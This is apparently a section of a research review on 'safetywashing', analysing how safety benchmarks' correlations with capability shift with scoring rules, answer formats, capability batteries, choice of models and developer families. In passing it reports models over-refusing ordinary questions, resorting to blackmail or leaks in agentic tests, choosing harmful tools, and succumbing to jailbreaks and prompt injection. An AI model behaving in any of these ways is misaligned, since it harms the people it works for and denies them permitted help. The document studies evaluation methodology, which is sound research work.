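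Suppose a task has four criteria. An agent that refuses meets none of them and gets a safety score of 1. An agent that agrees to help but immediately calls the wrong tool also meets none and gets 1. An agent that meets two gets 0.5, even if it stopped only because it got confused. The official scoring software records refusals separately, but they don't affect this score.

This rule makes sense for measuring how much harm an agent could do today, but it is misleading as a measure of how willing the agent is to do harm. If the next model in the series were just as willing but better with tools, its safety score would fall.

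To test how much this matters, Wang and colleagues had another model, Gemini, judge how often each agent refused. Across 19 models, the refusal rate correlated at 0.69 with the AgentHarm safety score, so the two overlap, but some models rank quite differently on each. When the team used refusal rates instead of the safety score, the capability-adjusted correlation with jailbreak resistance fell only from 0.72 to 0.67, so this finding doesn't depend on counting failures as safe.

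InjecAgent scores also depend on how one counts replies that the scoring program can't use. Models produced valid output on 39% to 100% of its 300 items, and more capable models did so more often. Wang and colleagues left out the invalid replies in their main results, but also published results that count them all as successful attacks or all as safe responses. For Llama-3.1-8B, which gave valid output on 116 items, robustness is 32% without the invalid replies, 12% if they count as attacks and 74% if they count as safe.

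For the 18 models on which Wang and colleagues compare the safety benchmarks, the published scores give these Spearman correlations with GPQA:

| Treatment of invalid replies | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|
| Count as safe | 0.23 |
| Leave out | 0.30 |
| Count as successful attacks | 0.56 |

By the 40% limit, InjecAgent counts as independent of capability under two of these rules and as moderately correlated with it under the third. None of the rules is obviously wrong, because a garbled reply does no harm by itself but also gives no evidence that the agent would have resisted the attack. The choice of rule had less effect on Wang and colleagues' own conclusions, which are based on correlations adjusted for capability.

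### Shared format as a hidden cause

Two benchmarks can also rank models alike just because they share a format, such as multiple choice. Desai and colleagues looked for this effect in their benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, which use three formats: multiple choice, free text that must match a key, and free text graded by a language model. They correlated every pair of benchmarks and then used a regression to predict these correlations from two features of each pair, whether the benchmarks shared a concept and whether they shared a format. (They used a partial Mantel test, a method for data made up of pairs, which aren't independent because each benchmark appears in many of them.)

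Format and concept both predicted higher correlations, but format had about twice the weight (0.275 against 0.138). When the team reduced format to whether a language model graded the test, its weight rose to 0.526 and the weight for concept fell to -0.058, which is close to zero.

The second result is weaker than it looks, because most refusal tests use a language model as the judge, while most reasoning and comprehension tests don't. A regression can't cleanly separate the effect of using a judge from the effect of testing refusal when the two nearly coincide. The most informative case is SGBench-mcq, a refusal benchmark in multiple-choice form. It grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with other refusal tests, as you would expect if format mattered, but it is only one benchmark.

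Benchmark design also affected the results of bias tests, and it mattered more than the group the questions asked about. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on BBQ's gender questions agreed more with rankings on BBQ's race questions than with rankings on the gender questions of another benchmark, DecodingTrust. If "gender bias" is a real property of models, the two sets of gender questions should rank models similarly.

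The three factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found could be another case, because they also divide the benchmarks by scoring method. Which judge is used seems to matter less than whether one is used. When Wang and colleagues used a different judge for their blackmail and jailbreak tests, the new scores correlated with the old at 0.97 and 0.98.

Answer format could inflate the 2024 correlations in the same way. Eight of the 12 tests in Ren and colleagues' capability battery ask a model to choose among given answers. So do ETHICS, GPQA, QuALITY, ANLI and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, all of which correlated highly with capability. The jailbreak tests, which had low correlations, use free-text answers.

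Format can't be the whole explanation, though. The sycophancy test is also multiple choice, and its correlation is -0.668. TruthfulQA's combined score for written answers still correlates at 0.729, and MT-Bench, which grades free conversation, at 0.787. The small difference between TruthfulQA's 0.812 for multiple choice and 0.729 for written answers is perhaps the best available hint of how much multiple choice adds. A cleaner test would ask the same models the same safety questions in both formats and compare the correlations with capability.

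### Does the capability battery matter?

The researcher also chooses which benchmarks count as capability. This choice should matter less than the choice of safety metric when the benchmarks correlate as strongly with one another as they do in Ren and colleagues' battery. If every pair of tests correlated at 0.675, the mean for chat models, the average score on 12 tests would correlate at 0.998 with the average on 11 of them, so dropping one test would barely reorder the models. The 12-test average would correlate at 0.96 with the average on 12 completely different tests of the same kind.

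A short battery is riskier because, under the same assumption, the average of two tests correlates at 0.88 with the average of 12. Wang and colleagues used only two tests, MMLU and GPQA, so their capability correlations are probably a little weaker than a longer battery would give.

In the conference paper, Ren and colleagues checked the battery by removing one benchmark at a time and recalculating the capability scores. For base models, no removal had more than a small effect. For chat models, removing BBH had a medium effect, and removing any one of six others had a small effect. But they didn't record changes in the capability correlations, so the check doesn't show whether any safety benchmark would have changed category. The percentage changes they report for single models are also hard to interpret, because a tiny shift can double a score close to zero.

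The conference version of the study uses 14 capability tests, adding GPQA and the text-prediction test Wikitext to the preprint's 12, and covers 22 chat models instead of 26.

| Safety benchmark | Preprint | Conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| AdvGLUE | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| AdvGLUE++ | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Discrim-Eval | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 | 0.18 |
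| Sycophancy | -0.67 | -0.73 |
| WMDP | -0.89 | -0.86 |

No correlation moves by more than about 0.12, and only Discrim-Eval reaches the 40% limit. Apart from BBQ and MACHIAVELLI, whose signs flipped, the results are stable. This is a weak test of stability, since the two batteries share 12 benchmarks and the two panels share most of their models.

GPQA, one of the safety benchmarks in the preprint, helps define capability in the conference paper.

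#### Saturated tests

A benchmark is saturated when nearly all the models in a comparison score close to the maximum. Even in 2024, GPT-4o got 100% on COPA, 96% on PIQA and 94% on ARC Challenge, three of the 12 tests in the preprint's battery. The ranking of today's leading models on such tests would depend on a few odd questions and wrong answer keys. A capability score built from them would be noisy, which would weaken its correlation with other benchmarks and make safety benchmarks look more independent of capability than they are.

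Zhu cites a 2026 review that found nearly half of 60 benchmarks are saturated, older ones more often. The count depends on the definition of saturation. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study that builds a capability scale to compare the prices of AI services, finds one saturated benchmark under its strictest cut-off and six under its loosest. Its capability estimates were most precise for the best models, although its team had expected saturation to make them least precise there. The typical standard error was 0.084 for the most capable fifth of models and 0.187 for the least capable fifth, because companies and leaderboards test leading models on more benchmarks. A long, regularly updated battery can therefore largely avoid the problem, unlike a fixed battery from 2024.

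#### Exam knowledge and agentic skill

Most of the batteries discussed so far consist of exam-style questions, but many newer safety tests involve agents. Across the models Wang and colleagues tested, the average of MMLU and GPQA correlates at 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks. On Zhu's leaderboard data, the average correlation between benchmarks is 0.79, and tests that imitate paid work correlate with academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. The models in Zhu's data are more recent, and noise may account for some of the gap because Wang and colleagues ran the customer-service test only once per model, on 40 tasks.

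If exam scores miss part of what makes an agent capable, a safety test can seem unrelated to capability even though agentic skill raises its scores. Wang and colleagues checked for this by correlating their safety scores with customer-service success after adjusting for exam knowledge. The correlations for AgentHarm, InjecAgent and two R-Judge metrics ranged from -0.23 to +0.19, and none was clearly different from zero. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a study of this size could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more.

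Choosing a better agentic measure isn't easy either. In a pilot, the team found that the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call software functions correctly, rewarded strict syntax.

#### Published scores and scores from one protocol

Researchers can save money by copying capability scores from developers' announcements. But developers use different prompts, numbers of worked examples and ways of extracting answers, so two published MMLU scores may not be comparable. Wang and colleagues initially used published scores, but later tested every model on the same 500 MMLU questions and all 198 GPQA questions, using one procedure.

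They checked the effect by extracting the first principal component from the two capability tests and three safety scores, and looking at MMLU's loading, which here means its correlation with that component. They had decided beforehand that the loading should exceed 0.6. It was 0.42 with published scores and 0.74 with scores from their own procedure, so the check passed only when they measured capability consistently.

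Inconsistent scores on a capability measure generally weaken its correlations with safety benchmarks, as saturation does. This makes a safety benchmark look more distinct from capability, so a researcher who wants to present it that way has no incentive to fix the problem.

#### Swapping one capability index for another

No study seems to have kept a set of safety benchmarks fixed, swapped the capability index and counted how many benchmarks changed category. The nearest published case, from outside safety research, is *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent the capability of AI. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to rate the models those papers test. The team repeated the analysis with an index from Artificial Analysis, another organisation that tests models, for the 55% of papers where that was possible. The results for two of the three hypotheses kept the same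 sign. For the third, the typical lag behind the leading models fell to zero, and the team couldn't explain why.

Capability indices generally agree well with each other, but LMArena agrees with them less consistently. *The Price of Intelligence* reports a Spearman correlation of 0.93 between its own scale and Epoch AI's index across 504 models, and 0.70 between its scale and LMArena's ranking across 69 models (with the sign adjusted so that a higher rank is better). *Frontier Lag* finds a higher correlation, 0.918, between Epoch AI's index and LMArena ratings across 53 models. The 2024 study, which included LMArena among its safety benchmarks, found a correlation of 0.621 between LMArena and the capability score.

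The choice of capability index affects how much weight to give the correlation of about 0.10 between LMArena ratings and safety on *PropensityBench*. If LMArena ratings correlate with a broader capability score at 0.918, that score's correlation with safety could be anywhere from about -0.30 to +0.49. If they correlate at 0.621, the range is about -0.72 to +0.84. The extremes are unlikely, but a weak correlation with one index doesn't rule out a substantial correlation with another.

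## How the choice of models changes the result

Replacing some of the models can change a safety benchmark's correlation with general capability, even when the safety test, scoring rule and capability tests stay the same. Part of the change is due to chance, because most studies use few models. The rest depends on how much the models differ in size and age, and on which models the researchers had to leave out.

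### Chance in a small panel

A correlation computed from 26 models is an estimate, and another 26 models of the same kind would give a somewhat different one. A 95% confidence interval indicates the size of this variation. If researchers drew many sets of models at random from one large population and computed an interval from each set, about 95% of those intervals would contain the correlation for the whole population.

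The interval is lopsided for strong correlations, since no correlation can exceed 1. Statisticians therefore compute it on a stretched scale, which Ronald Fisher introduced:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

Here r is the correlation and ln is the natural logarithm. For Spearman correlations, Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample size requirements for estimating pearson, kendall and spearman correlations*, are the usual source for the standard error on this scale:

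standard error = √((1 + r²/2) / (n − 3))

where n is the number of models. Take a correlation of 0.40, the limit below which Ren and colleagues call a correlation low, from a panel of 26.

1. On the Fisher scale, 0.40 becomes 0.424.
2. The standard error is √(1.08 / 23), or 0.217.
3. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 0.00 to 0.85.
4. Converted back into correlations, that is 0.00 to 0.69.

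So the data fit a benchmark that has nothing to do with capability, and they fit one that follows it about as closely as two capability benchmarks follow each other. The same calculation for some of the 2024 results gives:

| Safety benchmark | Capability correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 0.812 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| MT-Bench | 0.787 | 0.53 to 0.91 |
| AdvGLUE | 0.655 | 0.32 to 0.84 |
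| AdvGLUE++ | 0.458 | 0.07 to 0.73 |
| Discrim-Eval | 0.332 | -0.07 to 0.64 |
| Human jailbreaks | -0.314 | -0.63 to 0.09 |
| Sycophancy | -0.668 | -0.85 to -0.34 |

With 26 models, a correlation has to be at least about 0.71 for its whole confidence interval to lie above the 0.40 limit, and about 0.01 or lower for the whole interval to lie below it. Of the 20 main results for chat models, six are clearly above the limit and nine are clearly below. The other five (AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++, Chatbot Arena, Discrim-Eval and CrowS-Pairs) could belong on either side, so the classification of benchmarks is less certain than it appears in the table of results.

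These intervals are also too narrow because the formula treats every model as an independent observation, but eight of the 26 are different sizes of Qwen1.5. The formula also works poorly with fewer than about 25 models or with very strong correlations. The team used the models it could download and run rather than drawing them at random from a population.

Adding models narrows the confidence interval around a correlation only slowly. With 53 models, the number Desai and colleagues used, an observed correlation of 0.40 has an interval of 0.13 to 0.61. Narrowing it to 0.30 to 0.49 would take roughly 300 models.

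### A trade-off that disappeared

The agent-safety audit by Wang and colleagues is the clearest demonstration, because the team kept adding models and published what happened to its earlier findings:

| Relationship | Smaller panel | Larger panel |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety | -0.64 (7 models) | +0.02 (18 models) |
| MMLU and R-Judge specificity | +0.85 (9 models) | +0.16 (20 models) |
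| R-Judge specificity and avoiding blackmail or leaks, adjusted for capability | +0.41 (18 models) | +0.23 (25 models) |
| Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | -0.44 (21 models) | -0.16 (40 models) |
| Capability and resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

An apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge specificity among seven models disappeared with 18 models. The trade-off had seemed plausible because a cautious model would refuse harmful tasks, which raises its AgentHarm score, but would also flag harmless records as unsafe, which lowers its R-Judge specificity. The team then drew seven-model subsets at random from the 18, and a quarter of them gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. This is about what would be expected by chance, since two unrelated rankings of seven models reach 0.5 roughly a quarter of the time. With 26 models, they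 would do so less than 1% of the time.

The larger panel doesn't prove that the two tests are unrelated either. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.02 from 18 models has an interval of about -0.45 to +0.48. Leaving out all of one developer's models moved the correlation to as low as -0.22 or as high as +0.39, depending on the developer.

The fall from 0.85 to 0.16 is harder to explain by sampling error. With nine models, the confidence interval around 0.85 runs from about 0.31 to 0.98, which excludes 0.16. The formula for the interval is unreliable with so few models, but the more likely problem is that the first nine were not a random sample of the later 20. A confidence interval accounts for chance in random sampling, but not for the bias that arises if the first models tested were the easiest ones to test.

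Early findings also tend to shrink because researchers look more closely at large correlations, and in a small panel of models, a few correlations will be large by chance.

The benchmarks measured these particular models precisely enough, but there were too few models, so testing each one on more questions would not have solved the problem. When Wang and colleagues resampled the questions in each test, the ranking of the models hardly changed. For every test with enough questions to check, the resampled ranking correlated with the original at 0.97 or more.

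#### What a panel of 18 can detect

A study's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true correlation that it would have a good chance (usually 80%) of finding statistically significant. Wang and colleagues estimated theirs at about 0.62 for 18 models. If the true correlation were 0.4, they would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting it.

The same kind of calculation gives about 0.53 for a panel of 26 models. A study the size of the 2024 one would therefore often fail to distinguish a low true correlation, such as 0.40, from zero.

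Very large effects do survive in small panels. One is the gap of 1.00 between capability's correlations with task success and with avoiding misconduct. In random subsets of only ten of the 20 models behind it, the gap always had the same sign, and in 97% of subsets it was at least 0.5. (This test reuses the same 20 models, so it can't show that other models would behave alike.)

#### Misconduct in the larger panel

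The correlation between capability and avoiding misconduct was -0.44 for the original 21 models (interval -0.85 to +0.09), -0.16 for all 40 models (interval -0.54 to +0.22), and +0.07 for the 19 new models alone. The correlation appears weaker in the 40-model panel than in the original one, but the interval for the change runs from -0.25 to +0.78. This includes zero, so the relationship may be the same in both panels.

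The team added the new models in two batches. The correlation was +0.54 among the first six and +0.01 among the next 13. Before testing the second batch, the team predicted that the correlation across all the models would lie between -0.20 and +0.25, and that its interval would exclude -0.44. The correlation fell in that range, but its interval included -0.44. The combined set includes the 21 models that first suggested the finding, so it isn't an independent test.

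Newer models may behave differently from older ones. The mix of developers doesn't seem to be the reason, because subsets of the larger panel with the original mix gave a median of -0.17. The correlation with jailbreak resistance moved the other way, from +0.08 to +0.34, but the interval for this change also includes zero. In the first version, capability appeared to have no effect on jailbreak resistance and to worsen misconduct, while in the second it appeared to improve jailbreak resistance modestly and have no clear effect on misconduct.

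### Panels with a wide range of models

The chat models in the 2024 panel range from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters. With sizes this varied, almost any test that is hard for a tiny model will rank the models in roughly the right order. The same test may do little to distinguish two large models of similar ability.

A standard formula from educational testing describes the effect. Suppose a safety score rises in a straight line with capability, with the same amount of scatter around the line everywhere, and the correlation over a wide panel is r. In a narrower panel, where the standard deviation of capability is only a fraction u of what it was, the expected correlation is

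r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the correlation between capability and the safety score is 0.80 in one set of models, it falls to 0.55 in a set with half the spread of capability and to 0.32 in a set with a quarter of the spread. The correlation counts as high in the first set and low in the last, although the same line relates the safety score to capability in all three.

In the capability scores that Ren and colleagues published in 2024, the standard deviation is about 3.0 for all 26 chat models and about 1.4 for the stronger half. A safety benchmark that correlates with capability at 0.80 across all 26 models should therefore correlate at only about 0.53 within the stronger half. This estimate uses a formula for Pearson correlations, but rank correlations shrink in a similar way. A panel of only leading models would have an even smaller spread of capability scores.

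The choice of models can even switch the correlation between two capability benchmarks from positive to negative. The Open LLM Leaderboard publicly ranks openly available models on six benchmarks, which form 15 pairs. Among all 4,576 models, every pair correlates positively. *BenchScope* (2026) analyses the 188 of these models with published scores for each subtask, and reports negative correlations between some of the benchmarks. In this subset, the negative association remained at -0.625 after adjustment for model size. It was -0.682 among 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, and -0.298 among 50 larger ones.

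Scores on the same two tests can rise together between a 7-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one, but diverge among models of similar size. The subset of models with published subtask scores is narrower, and these models may also differ from the rest in how their developers trained them.

Model size explains only part of the correlation between benchmarks. On the tasks Kearns analysed, size accounted for 12% to 52% of the variation in scores, and about three quarters of the average correlation between tasks remained after controlling for size.

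The safety scores also need to vary across models. When Wang and colleagues tested jailbreak resistance with a single template, 11 of 22 models tied for first place by refusing every request. After adjusting for capability, the correlation between this test and AgentHarm was 0.50. When they averaged over three templates, no model had a perfect score, and the correlation rose to 0.72. Leading models will tie more often on any test that is easy to pass.

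The appropriate range of models depends on the purpose. A company choosing between this year's leading models needs the correlation among those models, because a wide panel will overstate how well capability predicts their safety ranking. A wider panel suits someone checking a developer's claim that its new model is safer, because such claims usually compare it with older, weaker models.

### Old and new models in one panel

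A long period of time has the same effect as a wide range of sizes. In this invented example, a researcher tests three models from each of three generations:

| Generation | Capability ranks | Safety ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Middle | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Newest | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 |

Within each generation, the more capable model is always less safe, so the correlation is -1. Over all nine models it is +0.8, because each generation is both more capable and safer than the last. A benchmark designer who reported only the pooled figure would conclude that the test mostly measures capability. A buyer who used that figure to rank the newest models by safety would get the order backwards.

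Epoch AI's benchmark comparison could have the same problem. It found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The median over all pairs of its 15 benchmarks was 0.73, which Epoch AI takes as support for a single capability scale. Epoch AI's capability index is built from these same benchmarks, and its median correlation with them is 0.90, though its correlation with the least typical benchmark is only 0.46.

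Epoch AI illustrates its warning about long time spans with METR's time-horizon results, which run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and Fiction.liveBench, which covers only models released since December 2024. Models released six years apart rank the same way on almost any test. The Fiction.liveBench models are closer together, so their ranking can differ more from those on other benchmarks. Epoch AI adds that current models differ on METR's time horizons and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though both benchmarks correlate highly with others over the whole period.

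Epoch AI accepted pairs with as few as five models. For a correlation of 0.73 from five models, the formula above would give an interval from about -0.56 to +0.99, which is too wide to be of much use. The median over 105 pairs is much steadier because random errors partly cancel out. Inflation from a long time span doesn't cancel out, because it raises the correlation for nearly every pair. The gap between 0.79 and 0.68 may therefore understate how much mathematics, coding and reasoning differ among models of the same age.

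Epoch AI's 0.68 and the average correlation of 0.675 between the 2024 capability benchmarks agree partly by coincidence. The 2024 chat models all came out within about a year, so they differ mostly because of size, whereas Epoch AI's models differ largely because of when they were released.

### Closed models

Ren and colleagues left closed models, which companies offer only through their own services, out of the main analysis for technical reasons. Evaluation software often scores a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers, and these are hard to get from closed models. Some of the software didn't work with closed models at all.

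The appendix gives scores for one closed model, GPT-4o, on ten of the 12 capability tests, and it is clearly ahead of every open model. The models in the 2024 panel were therefore noticeably less capable than the best models of the time. Some of GPT-4o's results look doubtful, though. It scored 82.9% on MATH, which consists of competition problems, but only 68.7% on the much easier word problems of GSM8K. The most likely reason is that the scoring software failed to recognise some correct answers, the kind of problem that led the team to leave closed models out.

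A few missing models could change the correlation considerably if they are among the most capable. Across the 26 open models, the correlation between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks was -0.314. Adding one model that ranked first on both measures would move it to -0.17, and adding three that took the top three places on both, in the same order, would move it to +0.05. Adding one model that was the most capable but the least resistant would instead move it to -0.39.

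Later evidence suggests that including the missing models would have raised the correlation. In the larger panel of Wang and colleagues, which includes closed models, Anthropic and OpenAI models score as high as 0.98 or 0.99 on jailbreak resistance, while Mistral-Large scores 0.09 and DeepSeek-V3 0.37. This may be why their correlations are positive while those from 2024 are negative, although the jailbreak tests also differ.

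Closed models can also change what a benchmark measures. In 2024, scores on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, mostly reflected a model's knowledge. When Desai and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a sample of 1,000 WMDP questions, it refused 666, and the team counted refusals as wrong answers. A highly capable model then scores like a very weak one. If many models in a panel refused this often, WMDP's strong negative correlation with capability would weaken, and the score would partly measure refusal.

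Desai and colleagues included ten closed models among their 53 and avoided the need for probabilities by telling models to reply with a single letter. Wang and colleagues, however, had to drop GPT-5 from the R-Judge comparison because only 20% of its verdicts were usable. They also excluded Kimi K2.6 and two Nemotron 3 models because these gave usable answers to fewer than half of the capability questions or reasoned without stopping. The team applied these rules without regard to how safe a model looked, which prevents deliberate selection. But the panel is still limited to models that work with the testing software, and recent models that write long chains of reasoning are among the most likely to be missing.

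### Models from before and after October 2024

If relationships between benchmarks held only for old and weak models, the findings of 2024 would be of historical interest. Desai and colleagues checked this by repeating nine of their main analyses on the older and newer halves of their panel. These are six of them:

| What the team compared | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| How much more tests of one capability agree with each other than tests of one safety concept do | +0.21 | +0.38 |
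| How much more closely tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour track capability than other safety concepts | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Average correlation between refusal and over-refusal tests | -0.51 | -0.30 |
| How much more closely BBQ accuracy tracks reasoning than bias | +0.12 | +0.18 |
| How much more closely DecodingTrust-Fair tracks knowledge than bias | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| How much more scoring by a language model predicts agreement than a shared concept does | +0.43 | +0.84 |

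Eight of the nine results held in both halves. The exception was that OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, has less in common with capability tests than with other over-refusal tests. The difference was about the same in both halves (-0.38 and -0.36), but with half as many models its interval no longer excluded zero. The team attributes this to a loss of statistical power rather than a reversal, which seems right.

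The result most relevant to safetywashing is the weakest of the eight. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour track capability more closely than they track other safety concepts in both halves, but only by 0.04 and 0.06, and the team counted any positive difference as a success. The finding about BBQ accuracy is better supported because it was statistically significant in each half.

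Splitting the models by date also does not solve the problem of their wide range in capability. The newer half still runs from a Falcon model with one billion parameters to DeepSeek V3 with 685 billion. The findings extend beyond the models of 2023 and early 2024, but nobody has yet shown that they hold among frontier models of similar capability.

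## Model families and training recipes as confounders

The usual confidence interval for a correlation assumes that the models in the panel are independent observations, but models from one developer are not independent because they share training data, architecture and safety training. These shared choices can affect both capability and safety scores, so the developer is a confounder that can create or hide a correlation between them. The training recipe can do the same.

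### How much information 26 models contain

The 26 chat models that Ren and colleagues tested came from eight developers:

| Developer | Models | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen1.5, from 0.5 to 110 billion parameters | 8 |
| Meta | Three sizes of Llama-2, two of Llama-3 | 5 |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B and two Mixtral models | 3 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon | 3 |
| Google | Gemma 1.1 | 2 |
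| 01.AI | Yi | 2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek LLM | 2 |
| Databricks | DBRX | 1 |

If Alibaba's engineers choose a mild form of refusal training for Qwen1.5, all eight models in the family will refuse less often. Their scores on a refusal test will all reflect that same decision, so they are not eight independent observations.

Safety scores do cluster by model family. In *Libra-Leaderboard* (2024), which compares models on many safety tasks, the different versions of Llama had similar strengths and weaknesses, and so did the variants of GPT-4. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models from eight families on individual questions about images. Success on each question correlated at 0.67 on average between models in the same family and at 0.53 between models in different families. The paper calculated that the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. That probably overstates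 their dependence, because any two models tend to fail on the same hard questions, but the 0.53 correlation suggests that models from different developers aren't fully independent either.

Statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect. For an average over groups of m related observations, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two observations in the same group. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works through a test with 25 prompts from each template and a ρ of only 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the test is worth about 29% of its nominal number of prompts. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, reports that its 8,830 responses are worth about 1,716, because the same 350 prompts recur for every model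 and condition.

A correlation loses less information than an average does, because related models distort it only if they resemble each other on both variables. The Moulton factor, named after the economist Brent Moulton, takes this into account and also allows for groups of unequal size:

1 + (Σm²/n − 1) × ρ₁ × ρ₂

Here m is the number of models from each developer, n is the total, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations between two models of one developer in capability and in safety. For the 2024 chat models:

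1. The squared group sizes are 64, 25, 9, 9, 4, 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 120.
2. 120/26 is 4.6, and subtracting 1 leaves 3.6.
3. If both correlations are 0.5, their product is 0.25 and the factor is 1.9.
4. 26/1.9 is about 14.

The panel would then be roughly as informative as 14 independent models. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.40 would run from about −0.2 to 0.8, instead of 0.0 to 0.7.

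The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and it looks too high for capability. The published capability scores give a correlation of only about 0.15 between two chat models from the same developer, since most developers released both small and large models. If the safety correlation stays at 0.5, the effective number of models rises to about 20. But the Moulton factor assumes that safety changes with capability in the same way at every developer. If larger models are safer than smaller ones at Alibaba but less safe at Mistral, the number of developers, which is only eight, matters more than the number of models.

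### A correlation that reverses its sign

In this invented example, three families of three models each take a capability test and a safety test, and a higher number is better on both:

| Family | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 9 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 |

Inside each family, the more capable model is always the safer one, so the correlation is +1. Across all nine models, the two ranks differ by 6 for the six models of families A and C and by 0 for family B. The squared differences add up to 216, and

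ρ = 1 − (6 × 216) / (9 × 80) = −0.8

Safety scores can rise with capability within each developer's models but fall with capability when all the models are pooled. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It could arise if one developer made small models with thorough safety training and another made large ones with very little.

Both correlations are correct, but they apply to different decisions. A buyer choosing between models from different developers should expect the more capable one to be less safe. A developer deciding whether to train a larger model should expect its safety score to rise. Safetywashing mainly concerns the developer's decision. Developer C can raise its safety score from 1 to 3 just by scaling up and present this as safety progress. A researcher who computes only the overall correlation of −0.8 would conclude that the benchmark isn't open to safetywashing.

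### Capability and safety inside real developers

Wang and colleagues have the best published data for checking whether this happens in practice. Six developers in their larger panel had at least four models each, so the team could correlate capability with safety separately for each one:

| Developer | Models | Avoiding blackmail or leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
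| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Average, weighted by number of models | | −0.14 | +0.26 |

The averages are close to the correlations for the whole panel, which were −0.16 and +0.34, so there is no reversal like the one in the invented example. But the correlations differed greatly between developers. More capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI behaved better on both tests, while more capable models from Meta, Google and Mistral behaved worse on both.

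Chance could explain much of this variation between developers. Two unrelated rankings of four models have a correlation of at least 0.4, positive or negative, three quarters of the time. Even with OpenAI's eight models, a correlation would need to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the correlations vary across the six developers about as much as chance would produce for jailbreak resistance, and noticeably more for blackmail and leaks.

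The differences between developers at equal capability are better supported. The team ranked the models on safety, subtracted the rank that capability predicted, and measured how much of the remaining variation lay between developers. The effect size is about 0 if the developer makes no difference and 1 if it explains all of that variation. Across 33 models from seven developers, it was 0.34 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for resisting jailbreaks. Capability explains far less, since the squares of the two whole-panel correlations are about 3% and 12%.

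Three models with nearly the same capability scored very differently for avoiding blackmail and leaks. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.99, xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both have very high LMArena ratings, but in *PropensityBench* Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models most inclined to choose the harmful tool and Claude 4 Sonnet was among the least.

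The effect sizes don't depend on any one developer. They ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 for blackmail and leaks and from 0.41 to 0.69 for jailbreaks when each developer was left out in turn. But Wang and colleagues warn against a causal reading because their capability measure covers only exam knowledge. If one developer's models are better at agentic work than their exam scores suggest, part of that advantage will look like a developer effect on safety.

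Studies of single model families disagree about how scale affects safety. *SAGE* (2025) found that Llama-2 models were the safest, though they also refused often, which may make them less useful. Mistral's models and Microsoft's Phi-3 models were significantly less safe, and there was no apparent trend by size. *SafeRBench* (2025), which tests models that write out their reasoning, found that safety improved consistently with scale in the DeepSeek and Qwen3 series, but that very capable models can become overly helpful. In *HEARSAYBENCH*, large capability gains within the Claude and Gemini families brought little or no safety gain. A benchmark can therefore be open to safetywashing by one developer but not another.

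### Base models and chat models

The training recipe can change a capability correlation even when the developers stay the same. Ren and colleagues ran most of their benchmarks on both base models and chat models, and many of the chat models are tuned versions of the base models in the other panel. These are some of the capability correlations:

| Safety benchmark | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
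| ETHICS | 0.703 | 0.822 |
| WMDP | −0.906 | −0.886 |
| Sycophancy | −0.656 | −0.668 |
| HarmBench, direct harmful requests | −0.655 | −0.182 |
| HarmBench, human jailbreaks | −0.792 | −0.314 |
| HarmBench, TAP jailbreaks | −0.787 | −0.428 |
| HarmBench, GCG jailbreaks | −0.615 | −0.284 |
| MACHIAVELLI, ethical violations | 0.083 | −0.529 |
| CrowS-Pairs | −0.316 | 0.285 |
| IFEval | 0.166 | 0.578 |

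Ren and colleagues say their analysis generally doesn't change markedly with base models. That is true of ETHICS, WMDP and sycophancy, but not of the HarmBench tests. Resistance to jailbreaks is only mildly related to capability in chat models, but in base models the negative correlation is at least about as strong as the one for sycophancy.

A likely reason is that base models have not been trained to refuse. A small base model often responds to a harmful request with rambling text, which is scored as safe because it counts as a failed attack. A large one continues the text fluently and is more likely to produce the harmful content. Among chat models, the score depends more on the amount of refusal training, which varies a lot between developers of similar models.

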